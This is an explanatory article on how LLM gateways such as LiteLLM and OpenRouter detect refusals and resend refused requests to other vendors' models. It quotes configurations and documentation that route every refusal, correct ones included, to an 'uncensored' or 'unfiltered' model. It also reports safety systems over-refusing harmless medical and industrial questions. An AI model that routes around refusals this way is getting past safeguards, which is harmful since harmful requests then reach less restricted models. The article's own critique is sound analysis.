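# Refusal-triggered fallback in LLM routers and gateways

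## What a gateway does, and the forms a refusal takes

An LLM gateway, sometimes called a router, is a service or software library that sits between an application and several large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The application sends every request to the gateway, which forwards it to one of the models and returns the answer. If a model's servers are down or overloaded, the gateway can send the request elsewhere, often without the user noticing.

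Models, and the safety systems around them, sometimes refuse a request. In refusal-triggered fallback, a gateway treats the refusal as another kind of failure and resends the request to a different model without a person reviewing it. Some gateways do this, and the second model may come from a different company with different rules about what it will answer.

### One request, end to end

Many of the requests that safety systems block are harmless, and engineers call these blocks false positives. Rota (2026) described an example in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, a post on Microsoft's support forum. Rota's team runs a voice assistant that answers patients' questions about vaccination from government and public-health documents. The assistant could answer "Are vaccines safe?", but a filter in front of the model blocked "I heard they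 cause autism. Is this true?" The team had instructed the model to stay factual, not to debate misinformation and to refer people to healthcare professionals where appropriate, but the model never received the question. The filter returned an error that triggered the application's own fallback routine, which the team had not expected.

Rota doesn't mention a gateway in the post, but including one adds only one stop to the path. The patient (the end user) controls only the wording of the question. The operator, meaning the developer or organisation that builds the application, controls the standing instructions sent with each question, the source documents, the choice of model and the gateway's settings.

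The request then reaches the gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that PayPal built for itself. It authenticates the caller, reads the name of the requested model, looks that model up in a registry and checks that the caller may use it. It then fetches the credential for the company that serves the model, checks spending limits and translates the request into that company's format. When the answer comes back, the gateway translates it, counts tokens (the word fragments that vendors bill by) and records the cost. In the paper's benchmark, all of this added a median of 4 milliseconds.

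Here, PayPal is both the operator and the gateway company. More often the two are separate. The gateway company then writes the software and sets its defaults, and the operator configures the settings the gateway company offers.

Gateway documentation tends to use the word "provider" for two different parties behind the gateway. The vendor develops the model and sets its safeguards and usage policy, and the host runs the model on its servers. Sometimes one company does both, but in Rota's case OpenAI is the vendor and Microsoft, through its Azure cloud, is the host. PayPal's gateway likewise reaches Claude, whose vendor is Anthropic, through Google's cloud where it can.

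A refusal can come from the model, which the vendor trains to decline certain requests, or from checks the host adds. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure runs separate classification models on both the prompt and the model's output. They score four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm) at four severity levels, and operators can adjust some of the thresholds. Output that passes goes back through the gateway to the application, where the operator's code decides what the patient hears.

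### Why operators put a gateway there

Sasidharan and colleagues give four reasons for using a gateway, all problems that arise when each team in a large company connects directly to each vendor. Secret keys pile up in hundreds of applications. Nobody can see or cap total spending. Each integration logs and protects data differently. An application written for one vendor's format cannot use another vendor's model until someone changes the code. PayPal's gateway now serves more than 12,000 developers and supports over 100 models.

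A gateway's common format makes refusal-triggered fallback possible. With it, moving a failed request from one vendor to another takes a line of configuration rather than an engineering project. The starter configuration that OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, recommends for every project lists a Claude model and, one line below, a backup from OpenAI.

Gateways are also sold on reliability. OpenRouter's *What Is an LLM Gateway?* lists failover (switching to a backup when something breaks) alongside authentication, rate limits and cost tracking. Gateways can break too, and OpenRouter acknowledges that a database fault took down its own routing for roughly 50 minutes in August 2025.

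### Retry, host failover and model fallback

When a request fails, a gateway can do one of three things, and people use the words for them loosely.

A retry sends the same request to the same model again. This suits a dropped connection or a momentary overload, but Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal.

Host failover sends the request to a different host of the same model. OpenRouter does this by default. It moves any host with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue, then picks among the stable hosts, weighting each by one over its price squared. A host charging $1 per million tokens is therefore nine times as likely to go first as one charging $3. *ContinuityBench* (2026) notes that Amazon Bedrock and Azure OpenAI offer similar failover across their own regions.

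Model fallback sends the request to a different model. OpenRouter leaves this off until the operator supplies a list of models, because it changes which model answers. Refusal-triggered fallback is model fallback caused by a refusal, rather than by the usual outage or rate limit.

Retries and failover can overlap. The *Error Reference* in the documentation for LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, distinguishes retries, which stay within a "model group", from fallbacks, which move to another group. But if an operator puts deployments on different hosts in the same group, a LiteLLM retry may amount to host failover.

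OpenRouter treats a refusal as a problem with the model that switching hosts can't fix. This is right for refusals that come from the model's training, which is the same at every host. It is less clearly right for Rota's error, which came from Microsoft's filter. Another host serving the same OpenAI model would apply its own checks instead.

### Three forms of refusal

Every HTTP response carries a three-digit status code. A code of 200 means success, 400 to 499 means a problem with the request, and 500 or above means a problem on the server. A refusal can arrive with either a success code or an error code.

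A **content-filter error** is a block that arrives as a failed request. Azure's looks like this, slightly shortened from Microsoft's documentation:

```
HTTP 400
"error": {
  "message": "The response was filtered",
  "param": "prompt",
  "code": "content_filter",
  "status": 400
}
```

(The message is a little misleading, because the prompt triggered the classifier and there was no response to filter.) Software can recognise this refusal without interpreting the text, because `content_filter` always appears in the same field. Azure may also report which category was responsible. In *Azure OpenAI API*, another post on Microsoft's forum, dw-eastwind (2026) described a quotation system for industrial safety equipment that hit the same error when a customer asked for a gas detection tube, an ordinary workplace instrument. The filter flagged only one category, related to physical harm, at medium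 severity. The developer guessed that it had matched a chemical term in the product's name. Rota's post doesn't include a category breakdown. A volunteer who replied there blamed protections against medical misinformation, but Microsoft's list of filter categories doesn't include that, so the cause is unconfirmed.

A **classifier refusal** also comes from a separate safety system, but it arrives as a success. This is an abridged version of the sample in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*:

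```
HTTP 200
{
  "model": "claude-fable-5",
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": { "type": "refusal",
                    "category": "cyber" }
}
```

The response's content is empty, and its `stop_reason` field marks the refusal in a form software can read. An operator who doesn't check that field gets only a blank answer. Legitimate questions can trigger many such refusals. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions from RareBench, a rare-disease benchmark, each time with empty text and this marker. The three other models in the study refused none.

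Azure's filter produces this second form as well as the first. If it blocks the prompt, Azure returns an error. If the prompt passes but the generated text does not, Azure returns status 200 and sets the `finish_reason` field to `content_filter`.

The third form is a **written refusal**: the model itself declines, in ordinary prose. A developer posted this example, trimmed here, on OpenAI's forum under the title *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*:

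```
{
  "finish_reason": "stop",
  "message": {
    "content": "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that.",
    "refusal": null
  }
}
```

Nothing in this response distinguishes the apology from an ordinary answer. Any completed answer carries the value `stop`. OpenAI provides the `refusal` field for structured outputs, a mode in which the application requires answers in a fixed data format. An apology wouldn't fit that format, so the API puts it in a separate field where software can find it. The API doesn't do this in ordinary chat, so the `null` that the developer took for a bug is expected.

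Detecting a written refusal requires reading the text. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the usual options as searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", running a small classifier trained to spot refusals, or asking another general-purpose model to judge. Phrase search takes little compute, but its accuracy varies widely. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), it found only 36% of the refusals in 50 hand-labelled responses, while a dedicated safety model found 84%. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it matched human labels on 90.0% of the responses on which annotators agreed, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), pattern matching agreed with people on 80.0% of 200 responses and counted more refusals than they did.

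These figures come from different phrase lists applied to different models, so they don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that a gateway can't rely on a fixed list. Better detectors make mistakes too. The safety model that found 84% of refusals also mislabelled 12% of the genuine answers, and a gateway relying on it would discard those answers and pay for new ones. Some responses have no single correct label. Human annotators disagreed on about 11% of the responses in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, typically where the model asked for clarification or admitted a limitation and then helped in part.

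### What a status code catches

Most gateway rules about failure start from the status code, since every reply has one and reading it takes no extra work. As is typical, LiteLLM advises retrying after codes 408 (timeout), 429 (too many requests), and 500 and 503 (server trouble), but not after 400, because the request itself needs fixing.

A content-filter error returns status 400, as do malformed requests, misspelled model names and prompts too long for the model. A rule that resends only on 429 and the 500s will therefore never act on a refusal in any form. Resending on every error would cover content-filter errors, but it would also resend requests that failed because of a typo. To handle content-filter errors separately, the gateway has to read the error code inside the response as well as the status. LiteLLM does this so that it can keep a separate fallback list for content-policy errors.

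None of these rules catches classifier refusals or written refusals, because both arrive with status 200. Anthropic tells developers that monitoring only error rates won't detect its refusals. Its batch service, which processes many requests in one job, even marks a refused request as "succeeded". When a response is streamed, meaning the text reaches the user piece by piece as the model writes it, the status goes out first, so a block that comes partway through can't change it. OpenRouter lists this gap among the limits of its failover, which only errors trigger, so operators have to check for other bad responses themselves.

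The patient asking about autism could get three different results from a gateway that the operator has set to resend any error to a second vendor's model. If the host blocks the question with a 400, the second model can answer, and the patient probably hears the correct reply, that vaccines don't cause autism. If a classifier declines with a 200, the gateway passes along an empty answer and the voice line has nothing to read out. If the model writes an apology, the patient hears the apology. The question and its negligible risk are the same in all three cases, and only the form of the refusal differs. The host or vendor chooses that form, and may well have chosen it for engineering convenience.

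### Questions to ask of any gateway

It follows that "does this gateway fall back on refusals?" is too coarse a question. Three narrower ones do better.

A gateway may identify a failure by any error, a specific error code, a marker inside a successful response, or (rarely, because of the trouble described above) the text itself.

On OpenRouter, the operator chooses the backup models, while Anthropic offers a setting under which Anthropic chooses them. Whoever chooses the models also decides whose safeguards apply to the request next.

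Is the caller, meaning the application that sent the request, told which model answered? OpenRouter puts the answering model's name in the response's `model` field. LiteLLM reports a successful fallback only in the response headers, a block of technical data that accompanies the reply and that many applications never read. The `model` field can settle real questions. The researchers who tested Claude Fable 5 had understood from Anthropic's release documentation that an older Claude model would take over refused queries, so they checked the field on all 1,945 refused items in their logs. It named Fable 5 every time. (Anthropic's API runs a fallback only when the request asks for one, which may be the whole explanation.)

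Even when a field names the model, the application has to trust the gateway to report it accurately. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited 10 commercial gateways and found cases of silent model substitution. They were concerned about gateways switching to cheaper models to save money, not to get past a refusal, but in both cases the application doesn't know about the switch. Asking the model for its name doesn't work, because the gateway can plant an answer in its instructions. They used fingerprinting instead, sending maths problems and factual questions and comparing the style and accuracy of the answers with those of known models. Few operators will run such tests, and a patient on a phone line can't.

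## LiteLLM: a separate fallback list for content-policy errors

LiteLLM is available as a Python library and as a proxy server that all of a company's applications can share. In both, a component called the router picks a model for each request and handles failed calls. The router treats content-policy blocks as a separate type of failure, for which operators can specify separate backup models.

LiteLLM's main documentation page for this feature, *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, describes three fallback lists. `content_policy_fallbacks` is for content-policy errors, `context_window_fallbacks` is for prompts too long for the model, and `fallbacks`, the general list, covers "all remaining errors", such as rate limits. Each entry pairs a model with one or more backups, which the router tries in order.

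LiteLLM keeps the lists separate because the failures need different remedies. A prompt that is too long needs a model that accepts longer prompts. For a prompt that a safety filter rejected, LiteLLM's *[New] Fallback Management Endpoints* suggests "a model with different content policies". The stated purpose of the content-policy list is therefore refusal-triggered fallback.

### Recognising a block

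Hosts word their blocks differently, so LiteLLM first converts every host's errors into a common set of types modelled on OpenAI's. The type for blocks is `ContentPolicyViolationError`, a special case of the status-400 error. According to LiteLLM's *Exception Mapping*, this type "enables content policy fallbacks".

LiteLLM translates provider errors by matching their text. When it added the type in January 2024, it classed an OpenAI or Azure error as a content-policy block if the text contained both `invalid_request_error` and `content_policy_violation`. For Claude, the documentation simulates a block with the words "content filtering policy". One of LiteLLM's tests includes the same words in a longer "Output blocked" error from OpenRouter with code 400.

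This method is brittle. Microsoft's sample of an Azure chat block has the code `content_filter` but neither of the two strings from January 2024, so the first version of the rule would have treated it as an ordinary bad request. LiteLLM must have widened the rule since, because its main documentation example starts with a block on an Azure chat model. But any host can still word a block in a way that the current rules miss. LiteLLM turns an error that it can't map at all into an `APIConnectionError`, which looks like a network fault. The router would then use the general fallback list, and the operator would see a connection problem instead of a refusal.

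The same January 2024 code contains some evidence of false positives. Several of LiteLLM's tests ask an image model for "A cute baby sea otter", and content-policy errors came up often enough that the developers changed the tests to ignore them. They explained in a comment that "OpenAI randomly raises these errors - skip when they occur", and left a matching comment about Azure. The comments don't include an error rate.

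According to OpenAI's error message, which the developers pasted into the code, the error may occur because the filter rejects something in the description that the image service generates from the user's prompt. The message also says that a retry may succeed. Later, in version 1.79.3, LiteLLM's developers replaced the prompt in their own health check for an Azure image model because it was violating the content policy.

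### From no fallback to a dedicated list

An undated LiteLLM commit, *fix(router.py): don't retry malformed / content policy violating errors (400 status code)*, made the router give up on any status-400 error without trying a backup, the opposite of what it does now. The commit answers issues #1316 and #1317, and the change that added the new error type is #1381, so the two probably date from around the same time. The router treated blocked prompts and malformed ones the same way, which is reasonable if a 400 always means that something is wrong with the request.

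LiteLLM's *Exception Mapping* (2024), a documentation file dated 9 January 2024, already includes `ContentPolicyViolationError`. The release notes for version 1.17.0 describe it as a way to catch errors from image generation models. Neither document mentions fallback. At that point, the new exception type only let an application's own code react to a block.

LiteLLM added the fallback list later in 2024. The commit that introduced the Azure-to-Claude example, *docs(reliability.md): add content policy fallback docs to proxy*, has no date, but it can't be older than 29 February 2024 because the example names a Claude model with that date stamp. The list existed by November, when LiteLLM (2024) merged a change (#6658) that extended an existing test of it.

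LiteLLM's `default_fallbacks` is a catch-all list for any model without backups of its own. The documentation recommends it for a model group that is "misconfigured / bad", but since the November change LiteLLM also uses it when a content-policy filter blocks an answer.

### The Azure-to-Claude example, step by step

The documentation's example sends blocked requests from a model on Azure to Claude. Without the credentials and addresses, the configuration is:

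```
model_list:
  - model_name: small-model
    litellm_params: {model: azure/chatgpt-v-2}
  - model_name: claude-opus
    litellm_params: {model: claude-opus-5}

litellm_settings:
  content_policy_fallbacks: [{"small-model": ["claude-opus"]}]
```

The operator chooses the names `small-model` and `claude-opus`. Each stands for a model group, which may contain several deployments but has only one here. The last line sets where the router sends a request that fails at `small-model` with a content-policy error.

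Suppose the vaccine assistant from Rota's post used this configuration, and a patient asked "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" The application sends the question to `small-model`. The call passes through an outer layer of code that handles fallbacks, then an inner layer that handles retries, according to LiteLLM's *Router Architecture (Fallbacks / Retries)*. Azure's filter blocks the question and returns status 400.

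LiteLLM matches the error's text and raises a `ContentPolicyViolationError`, which reaches the retry layer first. As of July 2025, the router code doesn't retry this error if the operator has set a content-policy fallback list. Skipping the retry saves time when the filter would block the same text again. It's less helpful with an erratic filter like the one that blocked the sea otter request, where a retry might have worked and kept the request with the first vendor.

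The fallback layer then looks up `small-model` in the content-policy list, finds `claude-opus` and calls it. LiteLLM's fallback loop changes the model name and some of the gateway's bookkeeping but not the messages, so Claude receives the patient's question and the operator's instructions exactly as Azure did, with no sign that a filter has already blocked them. The one exception is encrypted reasoning from earlier turns, which some vendors return so that their own models can continue from it. Another vendor can't decrypt it, so LiteLLM drops it and the backup model reasons from scratch.

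If Claude answers, the router returns the answer and the patient hears it. If Anthropic also blocks the question, the router looks for backups for `claude-opus` and finds none. The application then gets Azure's original error, with the message from the second failure added.

The proxy records each request in a spend log. For this one, the row would show:

- `model_group`: `claude-opus`
- `attempted_fallbacks`: 1
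- `original_model_group`: `small-model`

If `attempted_fallbacks` is 0, the model group that the application requested handled the call. The proxy overwrites any values the application supplies for these two fields, so the application can't misreport them.

These two fields show how often Claude answered in Azure's place, but not whether a filter or an outage caused each switch. To count refusal-triggered fallbacks, an operator has to write a logging function, which receives the original error from the fallback loop.

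### What happens without a content-policy list

LiteLLM calls the general list the most common kind of fallback, so many operators presumably set only that one. Its documentation is inconsistent about whether the general list then catches blocks. The main page says it covers the errors that the two special lists don't, which suggests that it doesn't catch blocks, but the page on management endpoints says it applies to "any error".

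In the July 2025 code, when a content-policy error arrives, the router checks whether any content-policy list exists. If none does, it logs "Defaulting to fallbacks, if available" and searches the general list for an entry for the model, then for the catch-all. An operator who named a Claude model as the backup for Azure outages would therefore also have requests fall back to Claude after content-policy errors, once any retries the settings allow have run.

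If a content-policy list exists but leaves out the model in question, the router returns the original error without checking the general list. This could easily surprise an operator who has general backups for ten models and no content-policy list. At first, a block on any of the ten sends the request to a backup. Once the operator adds a content-policy entry for one model, blocks on the other nine return errors.

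LiteLLM may have changed this behavior since July 2025, when its code used the same logic for overlong prompts and content-policy blocks. According to the current documentation, an entry for another model no longer stops an overlong prompt from reaching the general list. The documentation gives no equivalent rule for blocks, so operators would have to test that case.

Testing has also become slightly harder. Since version 1.85.0, the proxy has ignored the flag that simulated a content-policy error, so LiteLLM now tells operators to test in a non-production environment with a request that the first host actually rejects.

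### Filtered answers that arrive as successes

When Azure's filter blocks the generated text rather than the prompt, Azure returns a successful response marked `content_filter`, so the router has to raise the error itself.

The November 2024 code turns a filtered response into a `ContentPolicyViolationError` only if there is a content-policy fallback entry for the model or a default fallback. Otherwise, even if the model has an ordinary entry in the general fallback list, the code logs that no fallback is available and returns the response unchanged. The same configuration can therefore handle two blocks by the same filter differently, depending on whether the filter blocked the prompt or the response.

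The table is based on the July 2025 code for blocked prompts and the November 2024 code for filtered answers. Each row assumes that the operator has set only the fallback list named in that row.

| What the operator has set | Blocked prompt (status 400) | Filtered answer (status 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Content-policy list that includes the model | Goes to the backup | Goes to the backup |
| Content-policy list for other models only | Application gets the error | Application gets the filtered response |
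| General list that includes the model | Goes to the backup | Application gets the filtered response |
| Default fallbacks | Goes to the backup | Goes to the backup |
| No list | Application gets the error | Application gets the filtered response |

With streaming on, however, a filter can cut off an answer without LiteLLM trying a backup model. LiteLLM used to raise a content-policy error when a streamed OpenAI reply ended with the `content_filter` marker. Dholakia (2024), in *fix(utils.py): don't raise error on openai content filter during streaming*, removed that code in July 2024 because OpenAI itself sends the marker in the stream and doesn't raise an error. By the time the marker arrives, the user may have read half of the answer, and a second model would have to start again from the beginning.

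The tests for the November change cover only two values of `finish_reason`: `content_filter`, which triggers fallback, and `stop`, which doesn't. A Claude classifier refusal instead has a `stop_reason` of `refusal`. It would trigger fallback here only if LiteLLM translated that value into `content_filter`, and the fallback documentation doesn't specify whether it does.

### Who can set the lists

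The person who runs the gateway usually sets the lists in its configuration file, as in the example above. They can also set them while the gateway is running by sending a model, its backups and a `fallback_type` to an administrative endpoint (a web address that accepts commands). The `fallback_type` for this list is `content_policy`, and the default is `general`. Changes made this way take effect immediately, and LiteLLM stores them in a database.

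The endpoint checks that all the models exist, that no model is its own backup and that no backup appears twice. The documentation recommends this type of fallback for reaching a model with different policies, but the endpoint doesn't compare the vendors' usage policies, so the administrator has to judge whether they differ.

An application can also set fallbacks for each request. In the July 2025 code, these replace the lists that the gateway's operator configured. If the application sends a plain list of model names, the router uses it for every error instead of treating content-policy blocks separately. A developer who adds a backup model in this way to handle outages also chooses where refused requests go, perhaps without realising it.

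LiteLLM's proxy gives each application or team a key that permits certain models, and it now checks that key before trying a backup. In the documentation's example, a key covers OpenAI's models but not Claude. If the OpenAI model fails, the router skips the Claude backup and returns OpenAI's error. The check applies to every fallback list, including the default one. If the permission lookup itself fails, the proxy also skips the backup.

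This protection is fairly recent. Earlier releases sent requests to backup models that the caller had no permission to use, and operators who depend on that behavior can restore it by setting `enforce_fallback_model_access` to false. A similar check skips backups that would exceed the key's or user's budget, which matters if the first model is free and the backup isn't.

Setting `disable_fallbacks` on a request or a key turns off every kind of fallback, so the application gets the first model's error. LiteLLM's fallback page documents no setting that returns blocks to the application but keeps backups for outages. Under the July 2025 code, a content-policy list that omits the model has that effect for blocked prompts, but only as a by-product of how the router searches its lists. An operator who wants a refusal to stand could more safely use key permissions to deny the application access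 to other vendors' models, though this also prevents switching vendors during an outage.

### A custom rule that catches written refusals

A written refusal does not trigger any of the lists on its own, but LiteLLM documents one way to catch it. The operator can register functions under `post_call_rules`, which LiteLLM runs on each answer. A function returns true to accept the answer or false to fail the call. LiteLLM's sample function fails any answer that contains the phrase "i don't think i can answer", and the call then goes to a backup model.

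The sample rule is a poor refusal detector. It looks for one lowercase phrase, but models normally capitalize "I", so the rule will miss most refusals that use those very words unless LiteLLM converts the answer to lowercase first, which the page doesn't mention. It also misses the apology in the OpenAI forum post, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." If an operator fixes the capitalization, the rule will also reject good answers, such as an assistant telling a patient, "I don't think I can answer that without knowing your allergies, so please ask your pharmacist."

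A rule can run any code, so an operator could write a better function, even one that uses a trained refusal classifier. When the function detected a refusal, the call would still fail with an `APIResponseValidationError`, the type LiteLLM uses for broken rules, rather than a `ContentPolicyViolationError`. The July 2025 router sends requests that fail with that validation error to the general list. The backups that the operator chose for content-policy blocks therefore don't apply to written refusals, even when the same model declined the same question.

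The documentation titles this example "Fallback to uncensored model if llm refuses to answer". The rule does more than recover from false positives, because it sends every refusal, mistaken or correct, to a model chosen for having fewer restrictions. The vaccine question deserved an answer, and a backup with ordinary safeguards would have answered it. A single documentation sample isn't evidence of how many operators use such a rule, but it shows that LiteLLM's developers had this use in mind.

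## OpenRouter: moderation flags treated like outages

OpenRouter has a single list of backup models, while LiteLLM lets an operator name one set for content-policy blocks and another for everything else. On OpenRouter, adding a backup model in case of outages therefore also determines where refused requests go.

### Hosts first, then models

OpenRouter is a hosted service, so operators control it mainly through fields in each request rather than a configuration file. Host failover needs no field. The price-squared rule in OpenRouter's June 2026 guidance no longer describes how it picks a host by default. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, by November 2026 it was comparing hosts on real cost, speed and how often they fail or run out of capacity, then picking one at random, with better hosts more likely to be chosen. If the request fails, it picks again from the remaining hosts,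 unless the caller has set `allow_fallbacks` to false.

Model fallback starts only when the caller sends a `models` list in order of preference. By default, OpenRouter tries the first model's hosts before it moves to the second model. If the caller sets `partition` to `none`, OpenRouter instead looks across all the listed models for, for example, the fastest host, so the first model to receive a prompt and possibly refuse it can change between requests.

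OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* states that "any error" can trigger a fallback and gives four examples: prompts that are too long, rate limits, downtime and "moderation flags for filtered models". Its sample code lists a Claude model first and a community-made model derived from Meta's Llama 2 second, so the company evidently expects fallback lists to include models from different vendors.

"Any error" is a little too broad. OpenRouter says in its June guidance that a malformed request is returned to the caller, because fallback applies only to errors it classes as eligible. The guidance lists the same four conditions, including moderation flags, as the only triggers. The fallback page says that errors trigger fallback "by default", which suggests that a caller can change the rule, but it describes no setting for doing so.

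### Who raises a moderation flag

OpenRouter doesn't define "filtered models" on its fallback page, but its older pages help explain the term. In October 2024, OpenRouter's *Claude v2.0 (self-moderated)* listed an alternative to the standard version of the same Claude model. OpenRouter moderated the standard version itself, while the provider moderated the self-moderated version, which OpenRouter offered in collaboration with Anthropic. The two versions were otherwise identical for requests that passed moderation. The same question to the same model could therefore go through a different filter depending on which version the operator chose, and the only visible difference was the suffix `:beta`. A year later, OpenRouter's *Self-Moderated Variant* still explained the suffix in much the same way, as a model applying its own filtering instead of relying on an outside system.

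OpenRouter's newer documentation suggests that moderation still depends on the host. The `is_moderated` field in *TopProviderInfo* records whether a model's top provider moderates content, so an operator can't use it to learn whether the model's other hosts do.

The other detail is in the error that a flagged prompt produces. OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging* lists its contents:

- `reasons`: why the check flagged the input
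- `flagged_input`: the passage that caused the flag, shortened to 100 characters
- `provider_name`: the provider that requested moderation
- `model_slug`: the model

The third item refers to a provider that "requested" moderation, which suggests that OpenRouter runs some checks because providers require them. The documentation doesn't name the classifier.

This error can be more useful than Azure's. dw-eastwind had to guess which words in the gas detection tube request had triggered Azure's filter, and a `flagged_input` field would have shown them.

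It also complicates OpenRouter's claim in the June guidance that "a different provider can't fix" moderation refusals. If one host asked for the check, another host of the same model might not have. Trying that host before switching models would keep the request with the model the operator chose, including whatever the vendor trained it to decline. It's unclear whether OpenRouter does this. Its general rule of sending failed requests to the remaining hosts suggests that it does, but under the June guidance, moderation refusals go directly to the next model.

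Hosts and vendors also run their own filters, and OpenRouter converts their errors into two types, `content_policy_violation` for a block by a filter and `refusal` for an explicit refusal by the model. In July 2026 both had status 400, the same code as a misspelled parameter. By November, OpenRouter had moved both to 403, whatever status the host had used, reasoning that the host had understood the request and declined it.

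That separates refusals from typos, but a 403 from OpenRouter can also mean that the key lacks permission, that the account has spent its budget, or that a guardrail blocked the request. Guardrails are rules that the customer sets up on OpenRouter, such as a content filter, and they act before any host sees the prompt. OpenRouter doesn't say whether a guardrail block triggers a model fallback. An application that needs to know why a request failed has to read `error_type`. For blocks by a host or model, the error also includes the name of the host or model that declined and its original message.

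### "Try an unfiltered model"

OpenRouter's June guidance sorts predictable causes of failure into four groups. Outages and rate limits are infrastructure problems, which a second host can solve. Overlong prompts and moderation refusals are "model problems", which a second model can solve. OpenRouter recommends a model with a larger context window for an overlong prompt, and for a moderation refusal it advises users to "try an unfiltered model".

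The two remedies look alike in the company's table, but they address different kinds of failure. A context-length error means the prompt is too long for the model, while a moderation flag is a judgement about the request and may be wrong. The flag on the gas detection tube request was a mistake, and an ordinary model from another vendor, with its own safeguards, would very likely have quoted a price. An unfiltered model would have quoted one too, but it would also answer requests that the first filter correctly blocked. The guidance doesn't distinguish these cases or mention false positives as the reason for its advice.

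The configuration that OpenRouter tells developers to copy is milder than its table. The production version lists a Claude model first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have their own usage policies, and none of the three vendors is unfiltered.

OpenRouter leaves model fallback off by default because the choice of model is "a decision only you can make". This is a good reason, and the design respects it to the extent that no backup model answers unless the caller has named it.

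But when a caller lists GPT-5.4 mini as a backup for Claude, it answers if Claude is down and also if Claude refuses, because OpenRouter chose to make refusals a trigger. OpenRouter recommends a fallback list for every project from the first day, as a cheap safety net, so many developers who add one will be thinking about outages.

An operator who wants refusals to stand can leave out the list of fallback models. Host failover still covers trouble at a single host, but not cases where a model has only one host or all its hosts fail together. The application can instead handle model fallback itself by sending the request without a list, reading `error_type`, and resending to the backup for `rate_limit_exceeded` or `provider_overloaded` but not for `refusal` or `content_policy_violation`. This takes little code, but people pay for a gateway to avoid writing it.

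### The `fallbacks` parameter

OpenRouter accepts requests in several formats, including Anthropic's, so that a program written for Claude can switch to OpenRouter by changing the address it calls. On this endpoint a caller can write the backup list as `fallbacks`, a parameter that Anthropic designed for resending refused requests to another Claude model. OpenRouter's example, shortened, is:

```
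model: "anthropic/claude-sonnet-4.5",
fallbacks: [{ model: "anthropic/claude-opus-4.1" }]
```

OpenRouter accepts Anthropic's format but converts the entries into its own `models` routing and doesn't use Anthropic's fallback system. The parameter therefore responds to rate limits and downtime as well as to moderation refusals. *Create a message*, OpenRouter's reference page for the endpoint, describes the entries as models to try if the first one "fails or refuses".

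Some differences from Anthropic's version cause a 400 error, so a developer who moves existing code to OpenRouter will find them at the first test. Each entry in `fallbacks` can contain only a model name, so OpenRouter rejects entries that change settings such as `max_tokens` for the backup attempt. It also rejects lists of more than three entries and requests that combine `fallbacks` with `models`.

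The difference in triggers produces no error. Suppose a developer has set up `fallbacks` so that an older Claude model takes over when the newest one's safety classifier declines a harmless biology question. If the developer then moves to OpenRouter by changing only the address in the code, the older model also takes over whenever the newest one hits a rate limit, so users get a weaker model during busy periods.

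The move may also loosen the limit on where refused requests can go. OpenRouter's examples for `fallbacks` name only Claude models, but the company states no such restriction, and the `models` routing behind the parameter accepts any vendor. Another vendor's model would presumably work.

### Refusals that aren't errors

OpenRouter's June guidance lists moderation refusals among the triggers for model fallback, but OpenRouter also says that failover doesn't cover "non-error refusals". Both statements can be true if moderation refusals always arrive as errors. A classifier refusal arrives as a successful response, so on a plain reading of the June guidance, it would go back to the application without a second attempt.

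By November the documentation suggested the opposite. OpenRouter still says that a refusal returned as the model's completed output is not an error, citing Anthropic's `stop_reason` as the example, but adds that fallback to another model "still runs before any output is returned when routing allows it". The most natural reading is that a classifier refusal now triggers fallback even though OpenRouter doesn't count it as an error. The phrase "fails or refuses" on the endpoint's reference page fits that reading.

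The July copy of the error page doesn't include this sentence in its content policy section, so it's unclear whether OpenRouter changed its routing after July or only then documented what it already did. OpenRouter also doesn't define "when routing allows it", which presumably means that the caller supplied a list and some host can still take the request. Operators whose applications depend on this behavior should test it with a harmless request that a classifier is known to decline.

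Here is where each kind of refusal ends up when the caller has supplied a `models` list:

| How the refusal arrives | Does the next model get the request? |
|---|---|
| Content-filter error before any output | Yes |
| Classifier refusal before any output | Yes, on the November wording; no, on the June guidance |
| Written refusal | No |
| Block partway through a streamed answer | No |

The "no" for written refusals is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since OpenRouter describes no check that reads the text.

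Streaming also limits fallback, because OpenRouter stops trying alternatives once part of an answer has reached the application. It lists output filters among the common causes of failures at that stage. If a filter interrupts the vaccine assistant mid-sentence, the patient hears only the first part, and the application receives an error event and has to choose what to say next.

OpenRouter can still switch to a backup until the first words arrive. But by November it was sending the 200 status as soon as a host accepted the request, before the model had produced anything, even for requests without streaming. If the host's filter then blocks the request and every backup fails, the application gets a success code with an error in the body. Counting refusals by counting 403s will miss these cases.

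When a classifier refuses a request and there is no backup, the response still carries a machine-readable marker that depends on the request format. In Anthropic's format, OpenRouter leaves `stop_reason` unchanged. In OpenAI's chat format, it puts the refusal in the `refusal` field and sets `finish_reason` to `content_filter`.

### What the caller pays and can find out

OpenRouter charges for the model that answered. Its June guidance says that a request that fails at three providers before succeeding costs one completion, and one that fails everywhere costs nothing. OpenRouter also acknowledges exceptions that users have reported, including rate-limited requests and partial answers that used up credit. A classifier refusal with no backup does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it is a successful response with no content. OpenRouter warns on its error page that a host may charge for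 processing a prompt even if the model generates nothing, so the operator may pay for an empty answer.

OpenRouter charges the price of the model that answers, even if the caller asked for a cheaper one. If a small model's host often blocks harmless questions and a large model answers them, the operator's bill can rise without any increase in traffic.

OpenRouter's sample code prints the response's `model` field to show which model answered, but the field doesn't show why. If GPT-5.4 mini answers instead of Claude, the cause could be an outage, a rate limit or a refusal. Comparing the field with the model name in the request can also falsely suggest a fallback, because OpenRouter accepts aliases such as `~anthropic/claude-sonnet-latest`, and the response will presumably contain the specific model's name.

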